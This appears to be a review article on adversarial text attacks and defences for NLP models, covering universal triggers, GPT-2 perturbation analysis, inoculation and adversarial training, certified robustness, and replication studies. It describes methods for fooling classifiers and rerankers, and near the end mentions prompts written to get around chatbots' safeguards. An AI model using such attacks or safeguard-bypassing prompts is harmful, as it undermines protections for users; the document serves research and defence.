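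The question "When?" has no single correct answer, so picking the trigger's date isn't a mistake in itself. Wallace and colleagues also don't report how often models would have picked the answer under these conditions if it had been inserted alone. But they cite earlier work in which models often gave the same answer after everything but the question word was removed from a question, so this behavior isn't limited to triggers.

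### What happens inside the model

*How Perturbations Propagate* looks for causes in the network itself. Besides random characters, tokens, words and synonyms, it tests keyboard typos and shuffling the tokens within one stretch of text. The study measures how much the generated text changes (0 means not at all, 1 means completely) rather than counting errors, because the passages have no labels. It also measures the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. These are the results for the smallest GPT-2 at a perturbation rate of 30%.

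| Edit | Change in generated text | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Synonyms raised the NLL by 1.5, less than half the 3.5 increase from random words. But they changed the generated text about three quarters as much as random words did, even though most of the meaning should have survived. WordNet synonyms often have the wrong sense, so part of that change may be due to lost meaning.

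A higher NLL isn't always a failure. The study seems to calculate it on the edited text, and a good language model should find random tokens improbable. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens to choose from, so even a perfect model can't do better than an average of 10.8 on tokens drawn at random. If 30% of the tokens are random and the model does as well as before on the rest, the NLL is

$$0.3 \times 10.8 + 0.7 \times 3.92 \approx 6.0$$

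The measured value was 8.57, so the random tokens also made the surrounding text harder to predict, but nearly half of the increase was unavoidable.

The study then compares GPT-2's activations (the numbers computed inside the network) for clean and edited text in each of its 12 layers. Typos and random characters made them least similar, while shuffling left them fairly similar. This ranking is unreliable because a misspelled word usually splits into more tokens, which shifts the position of all later tokens, so the comparison pairs activations for different words. The study also estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy. Random tokens increased this number the most, while heavy character edits reduced it in the early layers.

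GPT-2 also has 144 attention heads, components that bring in information from other tokens. To find out which heads matter, the study uses activation patching, which runs the model on edited text but gives one head the output it produced on the clean text. If the NLL is 4 on clean text, 8 on edited text and 7.5 after patching, patching that head reverses 12.5% of the increase. Only random tokens and shuffling could be tested this way, because they leave the number of tokens unchanged.

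Restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to recovered the most, with a correlation of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. The correlation remained after the study controlled for each head's layer and the size of its weights. But the reason may be that these heads have a large influence on the output, in which case restoring them would help whether or not they copy tokens.

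The study better isolates the effect of word choice by running HotFlip on all six models and then putting random tokens in the same positions. HotFlip changed the generated text more than the random tokens did in every case. For the smallest GPT-2, the change was 0.25 with HotFlip and 0.18 with random tokens at an edit rate of 5%, and 0.64 and 0.57 at 30%. The choice of replacement therefore matters, as well as the number and position of the edits. The study does not show why a classifier labels a positive review negative, because it tests only language models on unlabelled text.

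Successful attacks also tend to produce unusual text. In *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, Ge, Hu and Zhao (2023) ran five attacks on three kinds of classifier and collected 20,981 edited texts. Editing raised average perplexity for every combination of attack, model and dataset. For PWWS against BERT on long film reviews, it rose from 93 to 185. Classifiers may be less reliable on text unlike their training data. But harmless edits might raise perplexity just as much, and Ge and colleagues didn't test any.

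### Retraining as a diagnosis

Another way to find the cause is to show the model some edited examples and see whether it recovers. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models that did well on an ordinary test set and badly on a challenge set, which is a test set built to expose a weakness. They trained each model a little further on examples from the challenge set, then tested it on both sets again. They distinguish three outcomes:

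1. The model recovers on the challenge set and stays as good on the original one. Its training data probably lacked such examples.
2. Neither score changes. The model itself probably has a weakness that examples don't fix.
3. The score on the original set falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, for instance because the same words go with different labels.

Liu and colleagues applied this to Adversarial SQuAD, made from Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, and to five challenge sets for inference that other researchers built from MultiNLI. The inference models were of the same two types that Wallace and colleagues used to find SNLI triggers.

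| Challenge set | What is different | Result of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | Recovery |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | Recovery |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Hardly any change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the premise | Hardly any change |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentences about quantities | Recovery, with a loss on the original set |
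| Adversarial SQuAD | A near-answer at the end of the paragraph | About 60% recovery, with a loss on the original set |

On the word overlap and negation sets, one model made up more than 90% of the difference after retraining on only 100 examples. This is less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set, so the missing examples were easy to supply. The model may still not understand "not", because the added phrase is always the same and the model may just have learned to ignore it.

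On the numerical set, one model's recovery was misleading because the model had learned artefacts in the set itself. It caught up after 100 examples, far too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and that 95% of those had the label "neutral". Three simple rules were enough to label over 80% of the examples correctly.

The second outcome is harder to interpret than Liu and colleagues suggest. A model that doesn't improve after a few hundred examples might improve after many thousands. Training also stopped when the score on the original data stopped rising, even if the model was still improving on the challenge data. On the length mismatch set, one of the two models had lost only 2.5 points before retraining, which is too little to indicate a fundamental weakness.

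Later work found the same trade-off. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) trained RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples of inference from tables. The model improved on the altered examples but got worse on the original test sets. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses the concern that inoculated question-answering models overfit to artefacts of the challenge set, as Jia and Liang's retrained model probably did when it learned to ignore the last sentence.

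### Training against triggers

A challenge set is fixed, but an attacker can search for a new trigger once a model has learned to resist the old one. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* tries to account for this by repeating the search during training. In each round, the program searches for triggers against the current model, adds them to the start of training reviews, keeps the correct labels, and trains the model on the edited reviews. Running 100 rounds took about two hours.

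According to the abstract, this raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%. The detailed results give a different starting point:

| Training data | Accuracy without triggers | Accuracy with triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original reviews, plus copies with triggers | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Reviews with triggers only | 83.9% | 48.8% |

The 12% seems to come from another experiment in the same project, one with the more readable triggers, such as "wondrously radiant vitality". If so, the abstract compares results for two different attacks, and the improvement under a single attack was larger than the abstract states.

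The final figure is still poor, since random guessing would get 50% of the reviews right. The tests also contain only negative reviews, and the project doesn't report results on positive reviews after retraining. The improvement could therefore come from the model predicting "negative" more often, without being any more robust.

The project concludes that the original weakness came from the dataset rather than the model, because training only on reviews with triggers gave the best result. The evidence is less clear by the standard of Liu and colleagues. Retraining closed a little over half of the gap between accuracy with and without triggers, which falls between their first and second outcomes. Many of the triggers were also words of praise, so the model was partly learning to disregard the opinion at the start of a review. That helps against this attack but could cause mistakes on real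 reviews.

### A guarantee for a list of replacements

A model that survives one search may not survive a better one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) wanted to prove that no attack limited to a set of allowed word replacements could succeed. They give each word $x_i$ of a text a list $S(x, i)$ of allowed replacements, which includes the word itself. The classifier is robust on the text if it classifies every combination of words from these lists correctly. Half of the IMDB reviews have at least $10^{31}$ combinations, so nobody can test them all.

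Instead, Jia and colleagues calculate a range that must contain the result for every combination. Suppose a toy classifier gives each word a score, adds the scores up and answers "positive" if the total is above 0. The text is "good film", and the allowed replacements are:

- good (0.8), great (1.2) or fine (0.3)
- film (0.1) or movie (−0.1)

The first word contributes between 0.3 and 1.2, and the second between −0.1 and 0.1, so the total is between 0.2 and 1.3 and the classifier predicts "positive" for all six versions. Interval bound propagation applies the same method to a neural network. It starts with a range for each number in each word's embedding, then computes the resulting ranges layer by layer.

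The ranges also cover values that no combination of words can produce, and this slack can grow from layer to layer. A model may thus be robust on a text without the method being able to prove it. To keep the ranges narrow, Jia and colleagues train the model to minimise

$$(1 - \kappa)\, \mathcal{L} + \kappa\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{max}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{max}}$ is the highest loss that the ranges allow, and $\kappa$ sets the balance. They compared this with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly edited copies of each training review. The table shows a CNN's accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

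| Training | Under a genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two columns, because the genetic attack may miss harmful edits and the certificate may fail to certify some robust reviews. For the model with certified training, it must be between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the model with data augmentation, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Computing the certificates for the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

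Certified training lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%. Whether that is worth it depends on how likely an attack is.

The guarantee covers only the words on the lists, which hold up to eight neighbours for each word. It no longer applies if an attacker uses an unlisted neighbour, misspells a word or inserts one. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work. The guarantee also depends on every listed replacement preserving the correct label. If a list contains a bad replacement, the model learns to give the wrong answer for it.

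One of their side experiments shows how easily a chain of neighbours leads to a different meaning. They grouped each word with its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on. One group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same approach to swapped characters as well as synonyms. The ranges widen with every layer, which is a problem for deeper networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges become too wide to be useful for BERT. Its own method certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews and 90.6% of Yelp reviews, again only against word substitution.

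### Does robustness carry over to other edits?

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) give the most detailed recent answer in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They tested models that score texts, such as rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. In most attacks, a search algorithm edited an irrelevant passage until the model ranked it first. In another test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and counted the attack as successful if the score went up.

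The researchers trained rerankers against either one kind of edit or several. The table shows attack success rates, with the average number of edit steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps, the maximum.

| Trained against | Simple character and word edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked language model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
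| Simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% |
| HotFlip swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% |
| Insertions | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.2% |
| Combination | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.3% |

Training the reranker on either simple edits or HotFlip's edits made it more resistant to both, but not to inserted sentences. Training on insertions almost eliminated that weakness but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with other edits. Training on a combination of these edits worked fairly well against everything except swaps from a masked language model, and it didn't reduce the quality of ordinary search results.

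The pattern varies by type of model. Tamber and colleagues also tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Training the reward models on insertions lowered the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 85.0%.

The high success rates partly reflect a very large search, which may try 256 candidates at each of its 512 steps. The number of steps is therefore more informative than the success rate. After a hundred edits, little of a short passage may be left, and a search that rewards relevance could produce a passage that really is relevant. Tamber and colleagues treat an edited irrelevant passage as irrelevant by definition, so they would count this as a success. Some of the successes with masked language model swaps may be of this kind, which would help explain why training hardly reduced them.

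*destroR* (2025) gives more encouraging results on transfer. It tested five attacks on Bangla models and reports that training against one attack also lowered the success of the others. Training against all five worked best, with BAE succeeding 51.7% of the time, compared with 56.2% after narrower training. The paper gives no figures for models without adversarial training, so its results don't show how much any of the training helped.

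The two findings are compatible if robustness carries over mainly between similar edits. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) concludes that it does for a BERT spam filter. Training on inserted characters protected the filter well against related character edits, but much less evenly against other kinds. It did little against homoglyphs, letters from another alphabet that look the same to a reader, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". The training had prepared the filter for misplaced Latin letters, but software treats a homoglyph as a different character. According to the study, closing this gap would probably require training on at least one attack of that type.

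## How thoroughly have these methods been studied?

Researchers have studied word replacement far more than insertions or changes of syntax, mostly on English reviews and news articles. The difference is hard to quantify because there seems to be no survey that counts these studies by type of edit, task, model and language.

### What the surveys count

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 on how NLP researchers evaluate models, a broader topic than testing with edited text. Of these, 192 come from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and 65 from the wider machine-learning literature. The reviewers searched the Anthology for variants of the word "evaluation" and left out papers that mainly present something new without a sustained critique of evaluation. That rule would exclude most papers that propose an attack.

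*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the subject. Its search terms were "robustness", "generalization", "OOD" (out-of-distribution, meaning data unlike the training data) and their synonyms. The reviewers read titles and abstracts and dropped papers that only mention robustness. They grouped the rest by keyword. A paper with several keywords can count more than once, so adding up the groups would overstate the number of papers.

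Any keyword search will probably miss some of this work, because researchers use several names for it. Cho and colleagues call their synonym tests "metamorphic testing", CheckList is a method of behavioural testing, and HANS is a challenge set.

Two other reviews are described as systematic. Sheykina, Palomba and De Lucia (2026), in *Exploring Perturbation Patterns and Impact in Adversarial Machine Learning*, cover attacks on images, graphs and text together. They find that perturbations of similar size can have very different effects. In the *International Journal of Web Information Systems*, Zhang, Ding and Wang classify a decade of text attacks, defences and detection methods, but they don't state in their abstract how many studies they reviewed.

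An older survey comes closest to a breakdown by edit. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, write that attacks on individual tokens are the most studied kind, and that replacement is by far the most popular of these. They also name insertion, deletion and reordering, but every edit in their table is a way of choosing a replacement:

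| Source of the replacement | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| Neighbours in an embedding space | 9 |
| Any token | 7 |
| Synonym list | 4 |
| Language model | 4 |
| Imitation of human errors | 3 |
| Characters that look alike | 2 |

Some papers appear in more than one row. The survey lists 15 papers on classification and 10 on models that produce text, such as translation systems. One paper is in both groups.

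These numbers are incomplete. HotFlip, for instance, attacks a classifier but isn't among the 15. Roth and colleagues also left out paraphrasing models, so their table can't show how rare syntactic edits are. In a later version of the survey, which gives more examples of edits, they cite six papers for replacements from a masked language model but only one for rules such as "What + noun → Which + noun".

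*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, lists eight papers on word substitution, six on character edits and five on paraphrasing. The newest papers in the first two groups are from 2024, while the newest on paraphrasing is from 2021. The list covers only common methods, but it suggests that paraphrasing attacks have received less attention lately.

Universal triggers have been studied less than attacks on single texts. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Processing*, a literature survey, describes them as a growing trend. But *Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information* notes that work on detecting attacks has dealt mostly with edits made for one text and seldom with universal triggers.

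### Coverage by type of edit

In this table, "rebuilt" means another team wrote its own version of an edit for a new model. This tests the general idea but not the published figures.

| Edit | Tasks tested | Newest models tested | Human validation | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers | Sentiment, inference, question answering, fact-checking, math problems | DeepSeek R1, with ordinary English sentences as triggers | Song and colleagues (naturalness), Rajeev and colleagues (meaning) | Song and colleagues reran the original search on another classifier |
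| Rule-based replacement and insertion | Sentiment, questions about paragraphs and photographs | DistilBERT | 26 experts for Ribeiro and colleagues' rules, none reported by Singh and colleagues | Not established |
| Input-specific word replacement | Sentiment, news topics, inference, fake news | Small versions of Qwen2.5 | 378 people, in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study | Dyrmishi and colleagues reran nine attacks |
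| Added sentences | Question answering, inference, math problems | DeepSeek R1 | Jia and Liang (100 sentences read, questions also put to people) | Rebuilt by Chen and colleagues |
| Syntactic edits | Sentiment, inference, question answering, academic knowledge | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Crowd workers, for Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrases | Rebuilt by Chen and colleagues |

The edits that researchers have tried on the newest models don't need gradients or probabilities from the model, so a tester can try them on any chatbot.

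Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 with both synonyms and inserted words, but a language model wrote the edits, so their results provide little evidence about rules like "good → fantastic". The second row could include these newer models if "rule-based" meant any synonym or inserted word.

Chen and colleagues tried their eight kinds of edit on sentiment, news and hate speech, but only with two versions of RoBERTa. Universal triggers aren't among the eight.

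Even when a table marks a method as validated by humans, the validation often involved few people. Dyrmishi and colleagues list 15 papers that introduced attacks on words or characters. Three used no human raters, and two didn't state how many they used. The median across the 13 papers with known numbers, including the three with no raters, was three people. TextBugger used far more, with 297.

Some of these counts may not be comparable. The same list gives ten participants for Morris, Lifland and colleagues' study of TextFooler and the genetic attack, but ten was the number of workers who rated each pair of texts, so the total may have been higher. Dyrmishi and colleagues also write that 12 of the earlier studies considered whether the texts seemed natural, but their list shows only seven that checked any aspect of naturalness, and 12 that checked whether people still gave the original label.

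### What became of the Amazon-review edits

Singh and colleagues describe their 2020 experiments as limited and say they plan to try more datasets and tasks. It is unclear whether a journal or conference published their preprint, who has cited it, or whether anyone has repeated its replacement and insertion tests on other data or models. Roth and colleagues' 2021 table leaves out the method, but the table has other gaps too.

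The same group's 2021 tests on consumer complaints come closest to a follow-up, but they aren't a repeat because the new words didn't come from a trigger search. Even a repeat wouldn't have been independent, since these tests came from the same bank.

Repeating the 2020 experiments exactly would be difficult. The paper gives the similarity and BERT thresholds, the dataset and most of the CNN's settings. It doesn't name the word list used to classify adjectives as positive or negative, or the part-of-speech tagger. Both affect which edits pass the filters. The paper lists only five of the rules that the researchers applied to the LSTM and DistilBERT. The text discusses DistilBERT's results after four word changes, but the table stops at three.

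A looser repeat would be easy. Someone could apply the five printed rules to reviews of another kind of product, run a current model on them and have people label the results. Random adjectives that pass the same filters would supply the missing baseline. This would answer the more useful question of whether such rules still matter, though it wouldn't confirm the original 3.9-point drop.

### Languages other than English

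Chinese shows how much an attack may have to change for another language. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification*, replace words with others that look similar, sound similar or have a similar meaning. ("Multimodal" refers to these three kinds of similarity, not to pictures or recordings.) The attack works in two stages:

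1. It decides which words to edit first. For each position, it combines a confidence score with a measure of how varied a masked language model's guesses for that position are.
2. It gets candidates from a dictionary, from a masked language model and from a small image network that compares the shapes of characters.

Wang and colleagues report success rates between 33.2% and 65.8% on BERT and RoBERTa. These rates don't measure how often the edited texts kept their labels.

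Similar-sounding characters are the Chinese counterpart of English typos. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound in Latin letters (pinyin) and then choosing a character, so a slip often produces the wrong character rather than a misspelled one. In one of the study's unedited laptop reviews, the reviewer mentions a coloured dot on the screen and mistakenly writes 哪里 ("where") instead of 那里 ("there"). The two words look and sound alike, and a reader can easily tell which one was meant. In other sentences, the wrong character could give a plausible new meaning, which happens less often with English typos such as "suberb".

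Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program that replaces words must first decide where each one begins and ends. The characters 研究生命 can be split into "study" and "life", or into "graduate student" and "fate". If the program chooses the second split in a sentence about studying life, it may look for synonyms of "graduate student" and produce nonsense. An attack that edits single characters avoids this problem, but a Chinese character usually carries meaning, so changing one is often closer to changing a word than to changing a letter.

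In a language with rich inflection, replacing one word can force changes to others. "Wagen" and "Auto" both mean "car" in German, but they have different genders, so replacing "Wagen" with "Auto" in "ein neuer Wagen" also requires changing "neuer" to "neues". An attack that replaces one word at a time will either make many grammatical errors or reject many good synonyms. It may also have trouble finding synonyms, because dictionaries list base forms, so the program has to convert each word to its base form and then inflect the synonym.

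Inflection can make syntactic edits easier. In German, "Der Regisseur lobte den Kritiker" and "Den Kritiker lobte der Regisseur" both mean that the director praised the critic, because the articles mark the subject and the object. Swapping the two nouns in the English sentence would reverse its meaning.

### Running the attacks again

Morris and colleagues warn that papers leave out small details that affect the results, so an attack reimplemented from its published description may not behave like the original. For instance, some programs split a text into tokens, discarded the original text and then edited the tokens, which could turn "aren't" into "aren'too". A similarity score might not catch this error, and two versions of the same attack could differ because only one had the bug.

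Researchers can run any of TextAttack's 16 attacks with a single command, and the library's paper compares its results with the published ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues used it to run nine attacks on three sets of reviews with the original authors' default settings, and drew on the 25,283 successful edited texts for their human study. They left out HotFlip because it didn't work with the newer BERT-based models.

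Two papers that share code may still report different numbers because they set different similarity limits, as probably happened with TextFooler on AG News. If a shared library contains a faulty version of an attack, everyone who uses it gets the same fault, and their results will agree despite the error.

The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) reports its own early test of edited texts from about ten papers on ParallelDots, a commercial text-analysis service. The service classified most of them correctly. The original researchers had made the texts to mislead other models, so this was a test of transfer rather than a failed replication. It suggests that a high success rate on a research model may be weak evidence of success on a commercial one.

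A recent replication got much closer to the original results. HateBench, published in 2025, tests whether hate-speech detectors recognise hateful text written by language models, including text that an attacker has edited to evade detection. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) generated new texts and reran the attacks. They confirm the overall findings but think bias in the datasets made the original figures slightly too high. OpenAI's newer moderation model was slightly more robust to the attacks than its predecessor.

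The data proved harder to reproduce than the conclusions. The original study's published materials didn't include the code for generating and labelling the texts, so Becker and colleagues had to write their own. They sent the same kinds of prompts to six of the original models, with these results:

| Model | Hateful texts, original study | Hateful texts, replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
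| GPT-4 | 312 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |

The first two models run on OpenAI's servers, where the company can change them. Both studies used the same two prompts, written to get around a model's safeguards. In the replication, only one of them still worked on GPT-3.5, and neither worked on GPT-4. Becker and colleagues could not restore the old behaviour.

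Changes to the models can't explain the last four rows, because anyone can download these models and the replication used the same versions. The labelling probably explains part of the increase, since people labelled the original texts and GPT-5-mini labelled most of the new ones. In a check of 100 texts from each model, GPT-5-mini disagreed with a human label on 36% of OPT's texts, mostly by calling harmless texts hateful. Across all the models checked, it disagreed on 12.4%. With this much disagreement, a small difference between the original and repeated attack results could come from the labelling rather than from the attacks or the detectors.
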